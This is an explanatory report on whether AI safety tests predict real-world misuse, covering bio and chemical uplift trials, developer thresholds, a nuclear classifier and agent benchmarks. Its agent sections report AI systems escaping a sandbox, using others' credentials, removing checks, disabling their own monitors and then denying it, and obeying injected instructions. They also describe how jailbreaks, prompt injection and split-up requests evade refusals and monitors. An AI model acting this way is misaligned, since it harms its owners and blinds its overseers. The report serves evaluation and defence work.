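*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured practical work in the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, and all participants had received four hours of training in using language models.

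The participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants had a goal for each task but no protocol. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

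Before the trial, the researchers registered completion of the three middle tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 participants with models achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although growing cells came close, with 68.8% of the model group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). The model group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell growing was larger and statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

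Nine successes in total are too few to show that models made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

They therefore did a further analysis, which combined results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that someone with a language model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. There was about an 85% probability that language models helped at all, and very little that they improved success more than 2.6 times. This analysis was not registered in advance, so it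 deserves less weight than one that was, but it uses much more of the data.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the model group. The models seem to have helped novices start and make progress, but not to have helped more of them finish within eight weeks. One reason for caution is that a patient attacker might have more time, and it is unclear what would have happened with it.

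*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers decide in advance on the smallest uplift that would matter, and then test whether the true effect is smaller, instead of reporting "no significant difference". It gives a fivefold improvement as an example of a worrying uplift. By that standard, the pooled estimate is more reassuring than the main result, because it makes an average gain of that size very unlikely for novices with mid-2025 models. The pooled estimate does not rule out a doubling, which could matter if many people tried.

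The participants' records suggest some reasons for the small effect. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they frequently gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. The model group sent in its first requests for DNA assembly materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were right about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Heavier users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than lighter users, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

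The trial could overstate or understate how much a model would help an attacker in practice. Participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, which an attacker working alone would not have, and they never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But four hours of training may be much less than a determined attacker would put in, and specialised biology software has improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

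### Why novices gained far more at a computer

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger gain. The team, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts working without them on three of the four sets with expert scores.

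This study was smaller and less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with a science background and programming experience, did the coding tasks. Some participants had tested language models before, and a few found published questions from two of the sets online. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them shows little about what an expert could do with more time. The gain is large enough that it would probably remain without these weaknesses, though perhaps not at exactly 4.16.

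The two findings are compatible because the studies left different work to the person. In Zhang and colleagues' study, somebody had already formulated the problem, and the person only had to answer it correctly. In the laboratory, a novice had to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's answer made sense and carry it out by hand, perhaps over several days. The models cannot explain the difference in results, because both studies used largely the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues' study is therefore evidence mostly about planning and knowledge, and the laboratory study is evidence mostly about practical work. Neither is evidence about access to materials or the chance of being caught.

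The size of a ratio also depends on how well people do without a model. If novices get 5% of questions right on their own, a fourfold improvement would only bring them to 20%. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so a perfect assistant could have raised that rate by a factor of at most about 1.8. The hardest tasks left more room for improvement, but too few people succeeded at them for the trial to measure improvement well.

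The studies do agree that people got less help from the models than the models could have given. Zhang and colleagues found that a model working alone often scored higher than a novice using one. A trial with inexperienced users may therefore underestimate what practised users could achieve, and the practical effect of an existing model may grow as people learn to use it. The safeguards did little to limit the participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting information with both beneficial and harmful uses.

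### What developers have found with newer models

No comparable public laboratory trial seems to exist for 2026 models, so the evidence about them comes mostly from work on paper. In one test of Mythos 5, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an invented disease. The task is beneficial, but it calls for some of the same planning as a harmful one. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

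When Anthropic ran the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using five biologists, the specialist teams narrowly outscored the generalists, although the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. With so few teams, one good or bad performance can reverse the order. No team worked without the model, so the exercise shows that generalists could roughly match specialists when both had it. The figure for time saved is only the graders' estimate.

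In a more direct test, five teams of three used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages, with the least for acquisition and production, but every plan had critical gaps. Experts who tested both new models found that the models presented overly optimistic plans and changed them only when challenged. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, people who knew how to question the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. If that holds generally, better models may help people with training before they help complete novices, so a trial with novices would be a poor early warning.

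Anthropic says it could not empirically validate the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced, so it does not know whether they would work. It also plans to stop using an automated test in which a model tries to design DNA that would pass suppliers' order screening, because it is increasingly concerned that the scores are a weak measure of biological viability. The scoring may reject some valid approaches and accept designs that would not function.

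### Chemical weapons

There is less evidence on chemical weapons. The automated tests in Anthropic's two system cards all concern biology, and there seems to be no public chemical counterpart to Hong and colleagues' trial. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran a planning trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. They worked separately, and independent experts graded the results. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, mostly at a moderate level. But with only three people in the comparison group, one unusually strong or weak participant could change the result considerably.

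The plans were plausible on paper, but Anthropic says they depended on physics nobody had validated and on problems of scaling up that the model could not solve. Participants also found arithmetic errors, and noticed that the model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had looked them up or invented them. A chemist can recalculate a figure before relying on it, but someone without that training may not realise it needs checking. An error that loses a few marks in a written trial could ruin the practical work.

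Three chemistry experts disagreed sharply about how much Mythos 5.1 helped. Two rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. The scale describes specialist-level help as a 3. If the first two experts gave that score, the median is 3 but the mean is 2, which the scale describes as saving an expert some time. The choice of average alone would therefore change the conclusion. The experts may have tried different tasks or had different ideas of what counts as help, but a panel of three is too small to tell.

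Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in new tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of support to efforts towards chemical weapons in certain settings where they operated a computer. The finding concerns the models' safeguards and willingness to help, and does not show that the help would have made a weapon more likely. But it suggests that a model's refusals in ordinary chat poorly predict whether it will refuse when it has tools.

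### How developers decide without knowing

Anthropic has to decide how to release each model without knowing what it would contribute to a real attack, and it uses two thresholds to do so. A model reaches *CB-1* if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches *CB-2* if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that novel weapons of this kind require, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

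| Model and date (2026) | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Treated as reached | Judged not reached, with much less confidence than before |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Treated as reached | Judged not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Treated as reached | Judged not reached |

Anthropic applies its CB-1 protections to Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it says it is difficult to be fully confident whether either model passes the threshold. These protections include classifiers that block requests and security against theft of the model. Anthropic treated Opus 5 the same way. Bengio and colleagues describe the same caution among several developers in 2025.

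The uncertainty led to a different formal answer for CB-2, where Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not reached it. The strongest evidence that it had reached the threshold came from the crop exercise, one of the automated biology tests and the red-teamers, several of whom said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist. Against this, Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, such as carrying out plans in which it had noticed flaws.

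Anthropic also explicitly gave less weight to impressive scores from short exercises because, in its experience, AI capabilities in real settings tend to lag behind results on well-specified tests. That experience comes mainly from software engineering, but Hong and colleagues' findings support the same view for novices in a laboratory. It is less clear how much to discount test scores for a skilled team with a newer model. Discounting them too much would lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too little protection, and no current test would reveal the mistake.

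Anthropic added safeguards despite the negative answer. It released the general version of Mythos 5, called Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and set up a separate access programme for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 received the same additional restrictions. Anthropic still thought that a sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the model. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

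The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the evidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers until Anthropic changed it to cover models that could functionally substitute for scarce experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. Yet in August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers without meeting the new threshold. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to say this and still conclude that no model had crossed the threshold. A reader who knows only that a model is "below CB-2" could easily conclude that it offers experts little help, which is not what Anthropic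 found.

### Nuclear weapons and the limits of secrecy

Tests of a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons are also hard to check, because most people who might check them are not allowed to see the information they would need. A tester may need classified knowledge to grade a model's answer about weapon design, and publishing the grades could reveal some of that knowledge. A private developer therefore cannot grade such answers by itself, and an outside researcher cannot repeat the test. In biology, developers also withhold prompts and transcripts that could be dangerous, but biologists outside government can run their own trials. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 and 5.1 set no threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons corresponding to CB-1, and there is even less public evidence on radiological weapons than on nuclear ones.

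Anthropic responded by working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year. The test results are not public, but Anthropic has described what followed. The NNSA prepared a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

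Anthropic and the NNSA validated the classifier on invented conversations, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. They could not use real ones because Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

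These figures also reveal something about the test data. If the classifier made no errors on harmless conversations, all its errors were missed harmful ones. Let h be the harmful share of the test set. Then

1 − 0.962 = h × (1 − 0.948), so h ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were therefore harmful, while almost all real conversations on nuclear subjects are presumably innocent. If the final test used about 300 conversations, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 80 independent trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%, by the usual 95% standard. Even a much lower rate can produce many false alarms in live use. In a made-up example, the classifier receives 100,000 innocent conversations and 20 harmful ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and the measured detection rate, it would flag 1,000 innocent conversations and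 19 harmful ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on a share of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led many people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that are hard to reproduce with synthetic data.

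The test had overstated the classifier's precision because what users talked about changed, and the evaluators could hardly have put that change into their data in advance. Anthropic nevertheless says that the classifier has worked well in live use. In the example it gives, the classifier caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than another run on the original test set, but red-teamers write deliberately harmful prompts, and a real proliferator would try to sound like a student. Anthropic's account includes no rate of false alarms or missed cases for live traffic, and missed cases would be especially hard to count.

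### Inside a laboratory, hospital or supplier

The difficulty is greater in organisations where dangerous subjects are part of the job. A toxicologist in a hospital asks about poisons, a virologist asks why a virus will not grow, and radiology staff ask how to handle and dispose of radioactive sources. Someone planning harm could send the same messages. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) makes the same point about nuclear research, where a provider may be unable to tell a legitimate scientist from someone trying to build a bomb. Test sets tend to contain clearer examples, so a safeguard that performs well on them may still block a good deal of legitimate work or miss a harmful request that looks ordinary.

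Uplift also has to be judged differently for insiders. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had equipment and materials but lacked experience. A malicious employee of a research laboratory may have all three, and a legitimate reason to be there at night. The model would add little to that employee's practical skill. It could add more in neighbouring fields where the employee has no training, and the red-teamers of Mythos 5 found that the model gave more help to people with more expertise. A small uplift for novices is therefore little reassurance about insiders. For most staff, whether the organisation would notice misuse matters more than uplift, and none of the four stand-ins measures that.

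A supplier has a different problem, because it receives an order with very little information about its purpose. A model might help a customer write a convincing justification, or help the supplier's staff check one. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 included planning for acquisition, but no real supplier could question the customer, ask for a licence or refuse the order. These checks would presumably stop some plans that look feasible on paper. How many depends on the supplier, so a test that imitates a careful supplier would overestimate the protection a careless one provides.

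Organisations with legitimate needs will often ask for exemptions from the safeguards, as Anthropic's programme for vetted biologists allows. Results obtained with the classifiers on do not apply to exempt users, and preventing misuse then depends heavily on who vets them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the companies that vetted them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that CB-1 describes. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the gap.

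Anthropic later used a model to search about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 62 conversations as high risk, not counting those from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The harm was probably small, but the episode makes tests of the classifiers weaker evidence of the protection actually in place. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 risk assessment. It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low.

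Some people try to misuse models for biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which it disrupted activity between December 2025 and August 2026. A news report from the Florida radio station WDBO (2026) mentions a request for help with making a virus more harmful. These cases show that the tests address a real demand. They cannot show how much the models would have helped the users, because Anthropic intervened. They also include only the attempts that Anthropic detected.

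An employer often has information that a model's developer lacks. A laboratory's biosafety officer knows which projects have approval, and a hospital pharmacist can find out whether a question about a toxic drug relates to a patient on the ward. A developer's classifier usually has only the text of the conversation. The organisation may therefore be better able to recognise a harmful request, if it records how its staff use the model and gives someone time to read the records.

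## What does an agent meet in a working organisation that a test leaves out?

In the biology and chemistry trials, the model gave advice and a person had to act on it. An agent sends the email, changes the record or places the order itself. To test whether someone could direct an agent to do harm, evaluators therefore have to give it systems to act on, and they nearly always use imitations.

### How agent misuse tests work

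Later tests followed the design of *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). It contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime, expanded to 440 versions by adding hints or leaving out details. In one task, the agent is told to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a particular order. The tools are short programs that have no effect outside the test, so the search tool returns an invented website and the email tool reports success without sending anything.

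The test gives each agent two scores. The refusal rate r is the share of tasks that the agent declines, as judged by another model. The harm score S measures how much of the harmful work the agent completes, mostly through fixed checks such as whether the email went to the right address. If q is the average harm score on the tasks that the agent does not refuse, then roughly

S ≈ (1 − r) × q.

The second factor matters because a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, might also impair the model's ability to do the task. GPT-4o lost little ability with a simple jailbreak. It refused only 13.6% of tasks and scored 84.2% on the rest, compared with 89.9% on harmless versions of the same tasks. This gives S ≈ 0.864 × 0.842 ≈ 0.73. Without the jailbreak, its harm score was 48.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score rose from 13.5% to 68.7% with the jailbreak. A jailbreak was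 hardly necessary for Mistral Large 2, which refused only 1.1% of the plain requests and scored 82.2%.

These models are long out of date, so their figures now matter less than the limits of the test's design. The user sends only one prompt, the tasks are fairly easy, and AgentHarm describes its synthetic tools as proxies for harm. A high refusal rate on AgentHarm shows that an agent recognises an openly criminal order.

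Some newer benchmarks use requests that nobody would expect an agent to refuse. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) slightly rewords ordinary coding tasks and uses a program to check each result for one particular kind of damage. In one task, the user asks for a script that merges one file into another without adding the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change. On average, four recent agents completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks, but only 37.0% without the damage being checked for. The share of tasks completed with damage ranged from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8.

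Those rates do not describe ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues searched for wordings that led an earlier agent to do damage and kept only the cases where it did. The results are still useful. Checking only whether the task got done would have missed most of the damage, and wordings found using weaker models also led stronger ones to do damage.

The choice of benchmark also affects which model looks safest. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such tests, most of which rely on sandboxes. The researchers ranked twelve models on four of the tests and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The result was 0.10 (p = 0.94), which shows no sign of agreement, since four unrelated rankings would average 0.25. This is presumably partly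 because the four tests cover different risks, such as obeying a malicious user and breaking rules to meet a target. Four tests are too few to exclude a modest correlation, but a buyer should not assume that the model with the best refusal score is also the hardest to hijack.

### A field study with real accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to working conditions. Six agents ran for two weeks, each with its own virtual machine, an email account, a memory stored in files and the ability to run commands. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents shared group chats with their owners, other agents and outsiders. The organisers encouraged the twenty AI researchers who took part to try to break the agents. The paper describes eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they mostly resisted.

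Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen. They did not estimate how often, or record every unsuccessful attempt. The software was new and unreliable, and a person prompted most of what the agents did. The setting was still a laboratory, with planted secrets and no IT department. But it had real accounts, several users and enough time for mistakes to build up, conditions that benchmarks tend to omit.

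### Real credentials and permissions

In a working organisation, an agent that gets stuck may use any password it finds, and that password lets it do everything the account is allowed to do, including things its task doesn't require. In a test like AgentHarm, the agent has only a few tools chosen for the task, so it has little extra access to misuse, and nobody depends on the systems it damages.

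In a post about measuring alignment, OpenAI describes using auditor agents that change a task and its surroundings to provoke misbehaviour in another model. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to complete tasks, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. These findings are evidence that such behaviour is possible, but they are little help in estimating how common it is, because the auditors use a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour and OpenAI gives no rates.

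An agent can also do damage with permissions that its owner gave it deliberately. In Shapira and colleagues' study, an outsider emailed a made-up secret to an agent called Ash and asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. After the outsider twice approved a more drastic solution, Ash wiped its own email setup and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner could still read the message on the email provider's website, and he had to reinstall the agent's email by hand. The damage from an irreversible action is easy to overlook in a test where the evaluator resets the sandbox before each run.

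### Unclear authority

Most tests have one user, and the agent's job is to follow that user's instructions unless they are harmful. In a housing office, a caseworker, a manager, a claimant and a contractor may all write to the same agent, sometimes about matters they have no say in. The agent has to work out what each person is entitled to ask for.

The agents in the field study carried out most requests from people other than their owners, provided that nothing looked harmful. One gave an outsider a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal its owner's social security number when someone asked for it directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email that contained it. This agent would have passed a refusal test that asked only the direct question. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agents lack a reliable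 picture of whom they serve, and tend to satisfy whoever has spoken most urgently or most recently.

An instruction from the right person can still be unclear about what it covers. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent told not to send chat messages switched off alerts meant for the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

Evaluators have a practical reason to avoid ambiguity, since they need to know what counts as a correct answer. When authority is unclear, the best response is often to ask a question, but Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that their grading can fail to credit a valid run in which the agent asks for more information. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents should ask before acting. Anyone designing such a test has to decide how much asking is too much, and the right limit probably differs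 between an office that pays invoices and one that drafts newsletters.

### Instructions in outside content

In a *prompt injection*, someone plants text in a web page, email or document so that an agent will read it and follow it as a command. The attack works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. Shapira and colleagues therefore regard this vulnerability as a structural feature of these systems that better engineering alone will not remove.

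AgentHarm excludes prompt injection by design, because all its harmful instructions come from the user. Other benchmarks cover it. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% to 47% of the time. But such tests usually plant a fixed text and check whether the agent obeys it during a single session.

The field study suggests that obvious attacks can fail while slow ones succeed. One agent resisted commands hidden in encoded text and in an image, and more than 14 variations on a fake administrator message. Ash, however, agreed to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server with an outsider, and kept a link to it in its memory. The outsider could edit the document, and when he later added harmful rules, Ash removed people from the server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the document with another agent without being asked.

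The document was harmless when Ash accepted it, so a test that day would have found nothing wrong. A housing office has many documents that can change later, such as a contractor's online terms or a manual that several organisations can edit.

An agent can also follow the wrong instructions when no attacker has planted them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public programming challenge. The user had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the challenge's instructions were to submit results to a public site. The model got out of its sandbox to follow the challenge's instructions and published its work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it.

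A filter for malicious text would not have caught these instructions, because they were normal for the site and wrong only for this user. Benchmarks with hostile injections may therefore overstate how well an agent will handle innocent instructions, which are far more common at work.

### Long runs, memory and other agents

The public submission was one of several failures that OpenAI reported on 20 July 2026. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had given a limited number of staff monitored access to it. OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had not captured the behaviour that followed. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In the programming challenge, it took an hour to find a way out, so a thirty-minute test would have shown it complying throughout.

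In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. It got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. Controls that approve or block one action at a time are poorly suited to catching this, and so are tests that grade actions separately.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the internal situations where the model had misbehaved, a limited form of deployment simulation. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.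 It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and the disclosure but wrote that none of the failures was exactly unexpected. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, because a developer may expect a persistent agent to look for ways around restrictions and still have no test long enough to catch it doing so.

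OpenAI's most important claim for external validity is that improvement on the tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. If so, tests based on real failures can predict something about live use. But OpenAI gives no figures, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour. A test built from a known incident is also likely to be better at detecting a repeat than a new kind of failure. Severity also depends on the institution. In one of the low-severity cases, the model explored other running machines without good reason and tried and failed to reach some belonging to other employees. A hospital might have to treat a similar attempt to open patient systems as serious.

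An agent in a working organisation can also build up a much longer record than it would in a test. When the record grows too long for the model to process, the software usually condenses it, and the summary may omit a rule such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues also cite research in which refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens. AgentHarm typically uses about 2,000 to 6,000 tokens per task, or 0.5 to 1.5 million for its public set of 264 tasks. An agent that handles a housing case for a month could easily go far beyond the lengths at which anyone has measured its refusals.

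An agent may also start a new conversation without what it learned in the last one. One agent in Shapira and colleagues' study recognised an impostor in a group chat, but accepted the same person as its owner in a new private chat, where it had no record of its earlier suspicion. It then deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access.

Agents that work together can spread errors, but they can also help correct them. Two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. One of them also set up a background task with no end date. The cost was trivial, but nobody had decided that the work was worth doing. In another case, one agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like manipulation, and the second became more cautious. A test of one agent alone would show neither effect.

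### Harmful projects in ordinary pieces

An employee with bad intentions doesn't have to reveal them to the agent. He can divide the project into requests that resemble his normal work, spread them over several days, and do the incriminating part himself. The GTG-1002 operators divided their work in a similar way from outside, but an insider has the added advantage of legitimate access and plausible requests. AgentHarm doesn't test for this kind of misuse, because the user in its tests sends a single prompt that states the harmful purpose.

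*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can recognise misuse. Part of the benchmark uses harmful tasks, derived from those in AgentHarm, that researchers have divided into smaller requests. The whole environment is simulated, with an open-weight model writing both the agent's messages and the results of its tools. AI raters decide when the harm begins.

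In the same study, the monitors flagged a large share of the users whose harmful requests the agent was about to refuse anyway. The number of alerts would therefore overstate how much harm the monitors had prevented, and in an office somebody would have to investigate each alert.

The simulation may also make detection easier than at work. The monitor receives a record of the agent's activity, but a real insider might use the agent for only some of the steps and do the rest with a spreadsheet or a telephone. No public field study seems to have measured how often insiders succeed this way, so the evidence is thinner than for the other features of live work. The most relevant live result probably comes from the agent that withheld a social security number, then disclosed the email containing it when the person simply changed the request.

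### A procurement agent: a constructed example

In an invented example, a housing agency wants an agent to arrange building repairs and tests it with 50 openly corrupt requests, such as rigging a tender for a relative's firm. The agent refuses all 50. The IT department then creates the agent's account by copying the permissions of a manager who has left. The agent can therefore read sealed bids before the deadline and approve any order below £10,000 without a second signature.

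An employee wants his brother's firm to get a roofing job worth about £18,000. Over two weeks he makes these requests.

| Request | Why it looks ordinary | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the bids received so far | Staff often ask for summaries | He will pass the prices to his brother |
| Divide the work into two phases of £9,000 | Builders often work in phases | He wants to avoid the second signature |
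| Order both phases from the cheapest firm | The agency is supposed to save money | The firm belongs to his brother |

None of these requests resembles those in the refusal test. If the 50 test requests were a random sample of openly corrupt ones, the result would show with 95% confidence that the agent complies with fewer than about 6% of such requests, but we could not conclude anything from it about requests to summarise bids.

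The plan works only if the employee splits his request and the agent has excessive permissions. If the agent could not open sealed bids, the employee would learn nothing from his first request, and if it could not approve orders, a second person would see two orders for one roof. Stricter refusal training would help much less, because an agent that refused these requests would also refuse many honest employees who make the same ones.

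### How live use can be safer than the test

Suppose instead that the agency's finance system holds any second order to the same supplier until a manager has reviewed it. The employee's plan would probably fail, even with the same agent and the same requests. AgentHarm has no such checks. The agent's search finds a forger, its email goes through, and no bank or colleague questions what it does. For tasks that an agent can already do, its harm score may well overstate how much harm it would cause in an organisation with working controls.

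The organisation's own instructions to the agent can also reduce harm. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a basic instruction to refuse harmful requests, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 48.4% to 16.6% without the jailbreak and from 72.7% to 9.5% with it. The instruction was less effective for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which still scored 29.4% with the jailbreak, and almost useless for Mistral Large 2, which scored 79.5%. The researchers had not adapted the jailbreak to the new instruction, so a persistent attacker might do better. The instruction would also not stop the procurement employee, whose requests never look harmful.

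Live monitoring gives an organisation a chance to stop an agent partway through a task. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The service can stop the session if the agent seems to have misunderstood its instructions. But the review runs while the agent works, so OpenAI warns that an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and that stopping the session does not undo it. This monitoring should be more useful against an agent copying a thousand files than against one making a single bad payment.

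The agent itself may behave better in live use. OpenAI reports that models which often reason about how they are being graded heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The difference probably has to do with what those models thought the tests were measuring.

Many of the failures in Shapira and colleagues' study would have been harder to produce in a well-run organisation. The researchers did not restrict which tools the agents could use, and some agents had full administrative rights over their machines. Giving an agent its owner's permanent account number would have partly solved the impostor problem. When a researcher used guilt to pressure an agent called Ash into agreeing to leave its own server, a single message from its owner reversed the decision. The study therefore probably exaggerates the danger in an office with narrow permissions and attentive supervisors,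 and is a better guide to one that gives an agent a former manager's permissions and lets nobody look at the logs.

These protections work only if the agent cannot change them. The Korea Times reports that a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases, and did not yet have a satisfying explanation. An agency that relies on logs to catch a dishonest employee or a confused agent has to store those logs where neither can alter them.

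## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Invented case files and a mail tool that sends nothing make a test less like office work, and a capable model may also recognise from them that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. If the housing agency's agent refused all 50 corrupt requests partly because they looked staged, its refusals are weaker evidence of how it will respond to a real employee.

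In one of the few direct comparisons between a test and live work, all six models behaved worse in the test. Some experiments, however, support the usual fear that models behave well in tests and worse afterwards.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model's ability to recognise a test is fairly easy to measure, because evaluators can ask the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) showed models two records of an AI agent's work, in random order, and asked which was more likely to come from a test. It also loaded a single record into a model's context, as if the model had just done the work, and asked whether the record came from a test.

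Whether a model mentions a test unprompted is a separate question. To check, evaluators usually have a second model search the reasoning the first model writes as it works. A mention may be only a passing doubt. Souly and colleagues found that models often raised the possibility of a test and later reasoned confidently as though the work were real.

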